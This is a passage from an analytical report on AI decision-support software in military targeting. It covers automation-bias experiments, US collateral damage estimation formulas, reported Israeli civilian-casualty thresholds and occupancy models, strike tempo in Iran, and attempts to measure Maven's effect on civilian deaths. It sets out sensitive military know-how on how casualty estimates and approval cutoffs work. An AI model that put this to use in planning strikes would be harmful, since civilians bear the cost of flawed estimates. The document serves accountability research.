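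When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Among 423 online volunteers, the reversal rate was 67.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Accuracy could fall this far because the robot disagreed at random and participants' first answers were usually right, so its contradictions were usually wrong. The robot's human manner mattered little, since participants still reversed themselves in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that gave its verdicts only as text. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

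It is unclear how well results from students and volunteers apply to trained officers. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute for the junior staff who identify aircraft, but a later study by Kahn and colleagues weakens that argument, because its cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. The cadets were volunteers from one course and took the test three years after the public, so the study cannot prove that military training caused the difference. Serving officers have more training than cadets, which may help them, but they also face fatigue, orders and pressure to produce targets.

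In all these experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Lavender's users and the artillery targeter started from the software's choice, which may make disagreement less likely. The aircraft tests also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gives no warning. Some staff reportedly made this kind of error before the Minab strike.

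### Remedies for weak review

Researchers have tested ways of showing people the evidence behind a recommendation, with mixed results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they make users question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An officer reviewing a suspect would therefore probably gain more from a recording of a phone call than from a line saying the suspect "has militant contacts".

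Software can also make reviewers think before it shows its answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompts to reason more analytically reduced overtrust. But in their own study, participants had already chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it, so answering first doesn't prevent overtrust among people who are unsure of their answer.

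Supervisors could measure vigilance by inserting files they know are wrong. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The experiments also used essentially this method, since the researchers knew which advice was false and could count how often people followed it. They did not test whether inserting wrong files keeps reviewers alert over months of work. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera provides indirect evidence, finding that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

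The method needs many false files. If a reviewer refuses 4 out of 20, the reviewer's true refusal rate could be from about 6 to 44 per cent. The files must also resemble the software's real mistakes, because a file with a woman's name would test only whether the reviewer checks the target's sex. Staff must also be able to reliably remove the false files before anyone plans a strike.

A second reviewer who has not seen the score cannot defer to it. If two reviewers each catch 30 per cent of mistakes independently, together they catch 51 per cent. They catch far fewer if both rely on the same mistaken record. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict either, because people also defer to other people. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a human or a robot assistant, then faced a hypothetical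 choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After written advice from the assistant, 10 of the 21 cadets with a human and 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their answers. Of those 30, 28 changed again when they received the opposite advice. The experiment had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked twice. The results support having the second reviewer work blind, although the experiment did not test blind review.

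Recording refusals would show commanders whether review was having any effect. If a sample check finds that 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and reviewers refuse only 1 per cent, they are approving at least nine in ten of the wrong ones. Abraham's sources said the army had made such a check of Lavender's output, so it needed only the number of refusals to make the comparison. None of these experiments tested whether keeping a record changes how reviewers behave. A commander who set a quota for refusals might get refusals of correct nominations instead of better checks.

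The experiments give only weak evidence about limits on pace. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds people had less time and also could not see one feature of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. A limit would not necessarily prevent a large campaign. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the first day's strikes on Iran hit ten times as many targets as had been possible before Maven. About 42 reviewers on one 12-hour shift could have given each of those targets half an hour. However, reviewers could let the half hour run out without checking anything, and commanders would want exemptions for targets that might escape. If the same commanders decide which targets are urgent, they can use the exemptions to avoid the limit whenever it slows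 them down.

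## Estimating civilian deaths before a strike, and the limits set on them

A reviewer who is satisfied that a target is genuine still has to consider who else the strike would hit. Armed forces try to estimate this with a collateral damage estimate. Some also set a casualty threshold. If the expected number of civilian deaths exceeds it, they forbid the strike or require a more senior person to approve it.

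### The American calculation

The most detailed public account is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that a classified edition has since replaced. The method has five levels. At the first, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target, wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If the area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops there. Otherwise the analyst shrinks the area by assuming a guided weapon, and then a particular warhead and fuze. At these three levels, a person standing in the open outside the area should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth, the analyst assumes that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target, and assesses whether the blast would damage neighbouring buildings.

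If civilian buildings still lie inside the area, the analyst goes to the fifth level and estimates the casualties in each one:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor for a building is 1 if it reaches into the inner half of the hazard radius and 0.25 if it touches only the outer half. One of the warehouses at the suspected depot, with two buildings next to it, serves as an example. The example's numbers are all invented because the table of population densities is blank in the public copy.

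| | Apartment block | Sewing workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Total floor area | 7,200 sq ft | 10,000 sq ft |
| Share inside the hazard area | 50% | 40% |
| Affected floor area | 3,600 sq ft | 4,000 sq ft |
| People per 1,000 sq ft, day and night | 2 and 5 | 20 and 0 |
| Casualty factor | 1 | 0.25 |
| Expected casualties by day | 7.2 | 20 |
| Expected casualties by night | 18 | 0 |

The analyst adds the columns and rounds up, which gives 28 casualties by day and 18 by night. The worksheet does not separate the dead from the wounded. The analyst compares these totals with the cutoff value set in the rules of engagement for that operation. With a cutoff of 20, the estimate is "low" but carries the restriction "Night attack only". With a cutoff of 10, it is "high" at any hour, and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated it.

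The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders not to treat the result as a precise count. The method excludes unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, bombs that malfunction, and secondary explosions, which at an ammunition depot might well kill more people than the bomb. For a dynamic target such as the truck with the rocket tubes, the aircrew or a controller on the ground may make a quick verbal estimate, which the instruction calls a "degraded mode".

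### Deaths that the estimate cannot include

The calculation starts only after somebody has identified the target. If the target building serves both military and civilian purposes, it has a line on the worksheet, and the analyst counts everyone in the affected part as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. A building identified as purely military has no line, so if the warehouse is really a school with 150 pupils inside, the daytime estimate remains 28 and leaves out the pupils.

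This is a large gap because most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to a footnote in the same instruction. A more careful calculation of blast and population would not prevent those deaths.

Rules about imagery offer some protection. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* required images less than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The 2015 edition required analysts to warn the commander if they had no image from the past 90 days. It is not public whether this rule still applied in 2026. If it did, anyone who made an estimate for the Minab strike should have either looked at a recent image, which would have shown the school's separate walls and gates, or told the commander that the image was old.

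The air war against the Islamic State shows how far official figures on civilian deaths can fall below what investigators find on the ground. For *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, according to Common Dreams (2017). The US-led coalition's data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157, Democracy Now! (2017) reported. The rate found on the ground was 31 times higher, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large.

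The survey covered only northern Iraq, and the rate elsewhere may have been different. It also compared two counts made after the strikes, so it is only indirect evidence about the estimates made before them. But a military that misses most of the deaths it causes cannot tell when its forecasts are too low. In one of the cases, in September 2015, the coalition mistook the Razzo family's home in Mosul for an Islamic State headquarters and bombed it, killing four people, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017). An estimate that treated the house as a headquarters would have left out the family.

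### The Israeli limits

Yuval Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the Gaza war the army allowed officers to kill 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior suspect, and occasionally about 100 in a strike on a commander. The New York Times investigation found similar numbers and describes the sequence of orders that contained them. Its reporters verified the content of the orders with officers familiar with them. According to Kingsley, Israeli protocols have four risk levels, which allow zero, up to five, up to 10, or up to 20 civilian deaths.

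| Date | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often no expected civilian deaths, sometimes up to five, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike |
| 8 October 2023 | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| Two days later | The military removes the daily limit |
| 5 November 2023 | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
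| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes above that level, except on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Four officers told the Times that senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of the officers named Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander killed in late October 2023, as one of the targets. Airwars estimated that the strike on Biari killed at least 125 other people.

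The military acknowledges that its rules changed but said its methods had consistently followed the law. It called the war "unprecedented" and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the militants hiding among civilians, and the tunnels. A senior officer said the leadership had believed Israel's existence was at stake. The military maintains that the levels only determine who must approve a strike. Even if so, the order of 7 October mattered a great deal because it let a mid-ranking officer decide alone on a strike that might kill 20 civilians.

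### Estimating who is at home from phone signals

A threshold also depends on the estimate that officers compare with it. In earlier campaigns Israeli officers commonly watched a building at length before a strike. In this war they routinely used a much cruder model, 17 soldiers and officials told the Times. For this, the army split Gaza into 620 sectors, typically covering a few city blocks each, and estimated from cell-tower signals how many phones were in use in every sector. By comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels, it estimated the share of residents who had stayed. Officers then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

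people in the building = residents before the war × share of the sector's people who remain

The data that the military apparently published by mistake in 2024 has the same 620 blocks. Human Rights Watch found that the population figures in the data matched a ten-year-old census, and thought that the military used such data to predict civilian harm and to track evacuations.

A sector's total can be right while the estimate for every building in it is wrong. Suppose that ten houses had 20 residents each, that 160 of the 200 people fled, and that the other 40 gathered in two of the houses, 20 in each. The model divides the 40 evenly and estimates four people per house. Under a limit of 10 civilian deaths, an officer could approve a strike on any of the ten houses, although eight are empty and two hold 20 people each.

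Something like this seems to have happened on 16 November 2023 on the edge of Gaza City, where the military says it was attacking a tunnel. The bomb hit a house in which 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Most of the neighbourhood had left, but dozens of relatives had moved in. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people inside, at least 42 of whom died. If a fifth of the neighbourhood had remained, the model would have predicted about three people in the house, and it could not have predicted more than 16 in a sector that was losing people. Phone service had also failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so even a search for the residents' phones might have found nobody.

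Officers sometimes used better methods, such as hacking a target's phone to hear who was near him or trying to trace the phones of a building's other known residents. Tracing could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said they often lacked the time or resources for these methods, especially for low-ranking suspects. Hours also often passed between the estimate and the strike. From November, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy. The Israeli military did not address questions about the model in its reply to the Times. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets said reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, so the military had almost no way to find out how wrong the model was.

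### A limit per strike and a list of thousands

Before the war, Israel's list of people it would bomb in their homes had a few dozen names. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. The table applies a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike to lists of different lengths. It also shows the total deaths if the estimates averaged two per strike.

| Targets struck | Most expected deaths the limit permits | Expected deaths at an average of two |
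|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 37,000 | 740,000 | 74,000 |

At a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike, 37,000 strikes would allow 740,000 deaths, about a third of Gaza's population. Nobody planned for that total, and the army did not strike everyone on the list. But the permitted total grows with the list even if the limit stays the same, so the limit allows 740 times as many deaths for a list of 37,000 people as for a list of 50. To strike 1,000 people without exceeding the 1,000 deaths allowed for the list of 50, commanders would have to cut the limit from 20 to one.

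A limit sets the maximum number of expected civilian deaths in a strike, so multiplying it by the number of strikes does not predict how many people will die. Many targets are empty, and most estimates may be far below the maximum. In October 2023 Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, which Kingsley describes as almost five times the number in any comparable period Airwars had recorded anywhere. That is equal to about 1 per cent of the 11,000 targets Israel said it had struck by 1 November, though Airwars cannot have documented every death. A strike can also kill more people than the limit allows, as presumably happened at the Malaka house, because officers compare the limit with an estimate, which may be lower than the number of people actually there.

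Estimates of civilian deaths leave out misidentified suspects, because officers do not count them as civilians. If 10 per cent of the men marked as targets are not militants, about 100 of every 1,000 strikes will be on men who may well be civilians.

The short-lived limit of 500 civilians a day is the only reported Israeli rule that addressed the total across all strikes. The military hit an average of 444 targets a day over the first 27 days of the war, so it could have stayed within the limit only if its estimates averaged about one civilian per strike. Officials described the limit as a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, the West Point law professor, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have understood it as a quota to fill.

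### Proportionality and fixed numbers

The law sets no maximum number of civilian deaths for a strike. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each attack against its military advantage, and both depend on the target and the moment. Ten expected civilian deaths might be proportionate if the target is a rocket crew about to fire on a town, but excessive if it is a lookout asleep at home. Whether expected deaths fall above or below a set threshold therefore does not determine whether a strike is lawful.

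The proportionality test applies to each attack separately, so it does not limit total civilian deaths. A thousand strikes could each pass and together kill thousands of civilians. The result of each test also depends on the target's military value. Anonymous Israeli officials quoted by Just Security acknowledged that the military was now hitting targets it would not have considered worth the risk to civilians in less serious fighting. The expected military advantage must be concrete and direct. A junior fighter arguably matters more in a war to destroy his organisation than in a brief exchange of fire, but the importance of the whole war does not show what killing him at home would achieve.

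The Pentagon removed the fixed cutoff for expected civilian casualties from its doctrine in 2018, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, told the publication that such a number was a "forcing mechanism" that made commanders discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. With a cutoff, officers also work to the same limit, the hardest cases go to someone senior, and inspectors have a record they can check. A government can set the cutoff lower than the law requires, for instance to respect an ally's wishes.

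A single cutoff for expected civilian deaths ignores the differences between targets, and officers under pressure may treat it as permission. It also makes a rough estimate look exact. Defense Daily reports that confidence in the cutoff fell because the United States apparently did not check its forecasts against the casualties that followed. The same problem affects commanders who weigh the harm without a cutoff, since they start from the same estimates. The Pentagon says that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method. Larry Lewis, a researcher on civilian harm, replied that statistics on the tools' accuracy were practical and necessary because predicted and actual harm differed. Defense Daily notes that better calibration could also allow commanders to approve some strikes if the present method overestimates the danger in certain situations.

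## Tempo, scale and civilian harm

Supporters of targeting software say that it makes each strike less likely to kill civilians. Critics say that it lets armed forces carry out more strikes. Both can be right, because the total depends on two quantities:

total civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.2 civilians each, or 200 in all. New software halves the average to 0.1, and the force triples its strikes to 3,000. Civilian deaths rise to 300. With three times as many strikes, the average would have to fall by two-thirds to keep the total at 200.

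The two quantities can also affect each other. If a force strikes its best-documented targets first, the additional strikes will be based on weaker intelligence and may raise the average. But a faster campaign might end a war sooner, in which case some of the extra strikes would replace later ones.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

In the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck over 1,000 targets in Iran and Israel struck over 750 more, according to Cancian and Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The table tracks the US total from then on. The day 2 figure comes from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, the day 4 figure from Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), and the day 33 figure from Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). The other figures come from three US Central Command (CENTCOM)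 fact sheets, one covering the first 13 days, one covering the first 29 days and one issued on 6 April.

| End of | US targets struck so far | Approximate daily average since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | over 1,250 | 250 |
| Day 4 | over 2,000 | 375 |
| Day 13 | about 6,000 | 440 |
| Day 29 | over 11,000 | 310 |
| Day 33 | over 12,300 | 325 |
| Day 38 | over 13,000 | 140 |

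The total of 11,000 targets that Democracy Now! reported on day 32 was already three days old. On 8 April, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, again gave the final figure as more than 13,000, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026).

There is no complete count of later strikes. A ceasefire in April ended the main campaign, but *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran* (Singh, 2026) reported nightly attacks in July. In November, US officials told NBC News that the Pentagon had not disclosed most of its strikes from the previous two months, according to *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran* (DeCamp, 2026).

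Outside observers can confirm only a small part of the official totals. The Pentagon said that the United States and Israel had struck over 15,000 targets by day 14. Bloomberg's *Iranian Retaliation Widens as Conflict Escalates Across Gulf* (2026) reports that ACLED, which records violent events worldwide, had logged 1,879 US and Israeli hits by that day and attributed 218 of them to the United States. One recorded event can cover many targets, and Iran had cut off the internet, so the gap doesn't show that the Pentagon exaggerated. Airwars also warns that targets, strikes and munitions are different units. One strike may involve several bombs, and one target may take several strikes.

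Airwars concluded that the US and Israel hit targets faster in the opening days of the Iran campaign than in any other recent campaign by either country. It conservatively estimated that they hit a combined 1,000 targets a day in Iran for the first four days, and that Israel averaged 478 a day in the first weeks in Gaza. (Airwars divided 11,000 targets by 23 days; counting from 7 October to 1 November gives 26 days and an average of 423.) The US-led coalition against the Islamic State took six months to hit just over 3,000 targets.

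The record depends on adding together the targets hit by two air forces. The United States alone averaged about 500 targets a day over those four days, only slightly more than Israel had in Gaza. Israel said it hit 1,600 targets in Lebanon on one day in September 2024, more than the United States hit on its first day in Iran. But Lebanon borders Israel, and later that week the rate fell to 280 a day.

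Palantir credits software with much of the speed. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the company was making American service members "50 times more productive than the adversary". His comparison with the planning of the 2003 invasion of Iraq implies a far bigger gain, of 1,300 to 2,600 times per person. He published no data for either claim. According to Airwars, the US military said that it delivered roughly twice as much firepower in the first 24 hours in Iran as in the first 24 hours in Iraq in 2003. If planning became a thousand times more productive and firepower only doubled, planning labour can't have been the main limit on the opening attack.

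### What else limits the pace

The drop on the second day supports this. US forces had the same software on day 2 as on day 1 but struck only about a quarter as many targets. Cancian and Park explain that on the first day US forces worked through a target list that CENTCOM had long maintained. CENTCOM then probably began saving its long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each. The pace picked up between days 7 and 10, once Iran's air defences were weak enough for aircraft to fly over much of the country and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each.

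After day 10 the US rate settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, as aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Cancian and Park also think the original list was running out, and that staff needed time to identify, validate and plan attacks on new targets. Software such as Maven can help most with this staff work. According to Caine, about 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, and rapid detection matters more for those than for buildings already on a list.

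The weeks after day 10 are therefore better evidence that AI had an effect than the first day is. Israeli officers said that in earlier wars in Gaza, the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of valuable ones within three weeks. The United States kept up a faster rate in Iran for a month. But Iran is thousands of times larger than Gaza and has a national army, navy and missile industry, so there were many more targets to find.

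Political orders can override all these limits. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and the ceasefire later stopped the main campaign. By September, more than 100,000 people were using the Maven Smart System, while the United States was carrying out only limited, unannounced strikes on Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026).

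An opinion article, *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), claims that Maven "supported almost all" of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Hudson links to a Reuters report from 20 March, when the official count was still below 11,000, so the report is a doubtful source for that total. "Supported" could mean only that a target's record passed through the platform, which doesn't imply that the United States would have made fewer strikes without it.

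### The argument that AI reduces harm

Katrina Manson told Democracy Now! that Project Maven's backers hoped AI would bring accuracy and protect civilians as well as US and allied troops. Some of them were burdened by knowing how often the United States makes mistakes in war. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

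The best version of this argument starts from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's observation that misidentified targets cause most collateral damage incidents. Software could prevent some of those mistakes in several ways:

- A detector can mark people near a target whom a tired drone crew has missed.
- A program can compare every nomination with the no-strike list, even when staff are rushing to hit a moving vehicle.
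- Image comparison can reveal that a building has new walls, gates or a playground.
- Faster paperwork can leave officers more time to question a target.

If misidentification causes 60 per cent of civilian deaths and these checks prevent half of those deaths, civilian deaths per strike fall by 30 per cent. The force could then carry out about 43 per cent more strikes before total civilian deaths exceeded the old level.

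Each check also has a weakness. A camera above a house can't show the family inside, the no-strike list may be incomplete, and commanders may use the time saved to add targets. Hudson accepts that greater precision is "possible in principle" but argues that it depends on how old the data is and whether people have time to challenge the output.

None of the argument's supporters has published a measured fall in civilian deaths per strike. The closest they have come is a report, without numbers, that functions added to Maven after the strike on the Minab school had caught some anomalies. The claim is therefore not established, but the lack of published evidence isn't strong evidence against it, because the militaries that could test it keep the relevant records secret.

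### Somalia before and after Maven

Namir Shabibi of Airwars attempted a test in November 2026, published by Airwars as *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) and by The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson's reporting, Maven's software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The first, second and last rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article. The third row is deaths divided by strikes.

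| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | × 1.4 or more |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths were due to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike.

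The rise in harm per strike is also uncertain, because the earlier rate of one in seven strikes is based on only about nine incidents. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

US rules changed too. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the changes moved authority to approve strikes from the White House to lower-ranking commanders. Looser rules could account for both more strikes and more deaths per strike.

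The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so Shabibi's "before" period includes strikes made under both sets of rules. Splitting the data into three periods would help separate the effects of the rules from those of Maven. If harm per strike rose in March 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause. If it rose only after December, the evidence that Maven contributed would be stronger. But the first two periods have 64 strikes between them, so this comparison would also be imprecise.

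The records vary in quality. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and Airwars later added thousands of sources, mostly Somali media and social media. Such sources may have been easier to find for recent strikes than for old ones. In 2020, The Intercept reported that only 31 of 61 alleged incidents since 2007 had been either confirmed by AFRICOM, the US command for Africa, or rated "fair" by Airwars. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, archived in 2025, estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians. Shabibi's minimum for just four years is 104, so he probably included weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its estimates.

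It is also not known how many of the 153 strikes used Maven. Manson's book says that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. But the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the terrain there was not one of those new conditions. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

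Shabibi names several of these other factors and doesn't claim that Maven caused the deaths. He concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, and that conclusion is sound. Maven could still have prevented some deaths while the new rules caused more.

### The vehicle at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American cameras were pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed and that the ground commander called in an attack. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

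The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If this account is correct, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and a person then decided it was a threat, apparently without knowing who was in it. In a test of the detector, this detection would have counted as a success and improved its recall. Had Maven also missed the vehicle, the three men might have survived. Better detection can therefore increase civilian deaths if people attack what they detect without better evidence of what it is. The alert could also have saved the men if staff had used it to warn the commander of passing traffic.

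### Comparing campaigns in Yemen, Gaza and Iran

Another approach is to divide the civilian deaths monitors have documented by the number of targets the attackers claim. The death tolls below come from Airwars, except the toll for Iran in 2026, which comes from Human Rights Activists in Iran, CIVIC and Airwars (2026) and runs to 23 March.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Targets per day | Civilian deaths documented | Deaths per 100 targets |
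|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first month, 2023 | about 14,000 | 420 | more than 6,000 | 43 |
| Lebanon, first day of escalation, 2024 | 1,600 | 1,600 | at least 271 | 17 |
| US campaign in Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | more than 1,000 | 19 | at least 258 | 26 |
| Israeli campaign in Iran, 12 days, 2025 | 900 | 75 | more than 200 | 22 |
| US and Israeli campaign in Iran, 2026 | more than 15,000 by day 14 | 1,070 | at least 1,443 by day 24 | below 10 |

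Documented deaths per target were higher in the slow campaign in Yemen than in the much faster one in Iran, so a higher tempo does not necessarily mean more deaths per target. Israel in Gaza and the two allies in Iran all used targeting software, yet their rates differ more than fourfold, so the figures don't support a simple claim about AI either. Population density, the rules on civilian deaths and the kind of target probably matter more than software does. Iran's low figure is a verified minimum from a country without normal internet access, and it will rise if investigators find more of the dead.

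Yemen could provide a closer comparison. The United States bombed the Houthis, an armed group there, during the Biden administration and again in 2025. The enemy and terrain were the same, and CENTCOM was already using Maven by February 2024. A difference in deaths per target between the two campaigns would therefore be more likely to reflect rules or target choice than the arrival of AI.

An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism offers some support for that explanation. It linked civilian deaths to the rules for authorising strikes, using Airwars data on 884 US and coalition air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia between 2007 and May 2025. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, 2.3 civilians died for every combatant killed in the first months of Trump's second term, the highest ratio under any president examined. That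 ratio covers only a few months, though, and depends on correctly identifying the combatants.

That problem is greatest in Gaza, where the health ministry counts the dead without separating fighters from civilians. Anyone who wants the civilian share must therefore subtract an estimate of the fighters. For example, if 10,000 people have died, the share is 60 per cent if 4,000 of them were fighters and 80 per cent if 2,000 were. People who accept the same death toll can disagree widely about the share, depending on whether they count Hamas policemen or officials as fighters and how they treat unidentified bodies.

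If a military assumes that everyone its software marked was a fighter, the civilian share of deaths looks lower than it is. Even an accurate share would not isolate the effect of AI, because Israel loosened its limits on civilian deaths while expanding its use of the software.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three people. Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, no US official had publicly linked AI to individual strikes before.

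The Defense Department later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi construction student. His brother Anmar said a strike hit a parked car a few metres from Abdul-Rahman, and the family spent two days gathering his remains. In January 2025 the department sent a letter of condolence, which didn't explain the circumstances. Anmar said the family received no compensation from the US military.

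Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

The two answers are compatible only if the first is weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Investigators who didn't ask about AI would find no indication of it. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says they have never examined the technology used to choose targets. Moore's remark, however, was about the strikes as a whole, so it doesn't prove that a detector marked this car.

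Even if it did, AI may not have caused al-Rawi's death. He was standing near the car, so the software could have identified the target correctly while the staff failed to notice him or underestimated the blast. To find out, an investigator would need to know what the software marked, what the officers saw and whether anyone checked the street again before the strike.

### A comparison that could answer the question

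A good study would compare strikes made with and without the software on similar targets, under the same rules and in the same months. Militaries often introduce new software one unit at a time, which creates suitable groups. If one unit receives it in March and another in September, researchers can compare how civilian harm changes in each unit between those dates. To reliably detect a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, the study would need about 900 strikes in each group. Somalia had groups of 64 and 153 strikes, but Iran had more than enough strikes.

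A simpler test would use old cases. In 2022 the New York Times obtained more than 1,000 of the military's assessments of civilian harm. Testers could mix the files behind strikes known to be mistakes with files from sound ones, then count how many mistakes the software flags and how many valid targets it flags wrongly. This would put nobody at risk, but it wouldn't show what officers do with the software's warnings.

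To study real strikes, researchers would need these records for each one:

- which programs contributed to the nomination, and what they showed the officer
- who approved the strike, under which rules, and how long the check took
- the estimate of civilian harm
- what investigators later found on the ground, preferably without knowing whether AI was involved

They would also need the nominations that staff rejected, because a strike that software helped to prevent leaves no casualties to count.

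Part of this record already exists. Vice Admiral Whitworth said in 2025 that the NGA, which analyses satellite imagery for the US military, had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. The military could copy this label into the strike file. But casualty data has become scarcer. AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and it announced at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia between January and late November 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

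These records would measure harm per strike. To learn whether AI also increases the number of strikes, researchers would need planning logs that show whether approved targets or armed aircraft were in short supply each day. Faster nominations could have led to more strikes when aircraft were ready and staff had no approved targets for them, but not when a lack of aircraft was already delaying strikes on approved targets.

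## Whether targeting software should be regulated with autonomous weapons

For more than ten years, states have met in Geneva to discuss rules for autonomous weapons. The rules under discussion would not cover the Gospel, Lavender or the Maven Smart System if, as the armed forces that use them say, a person formally selects each target. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that attention to autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may matter more.

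Three invented systems make it easier to test the arguments about this gap. Each starts with 5,000 buildings that might hold ammunition.

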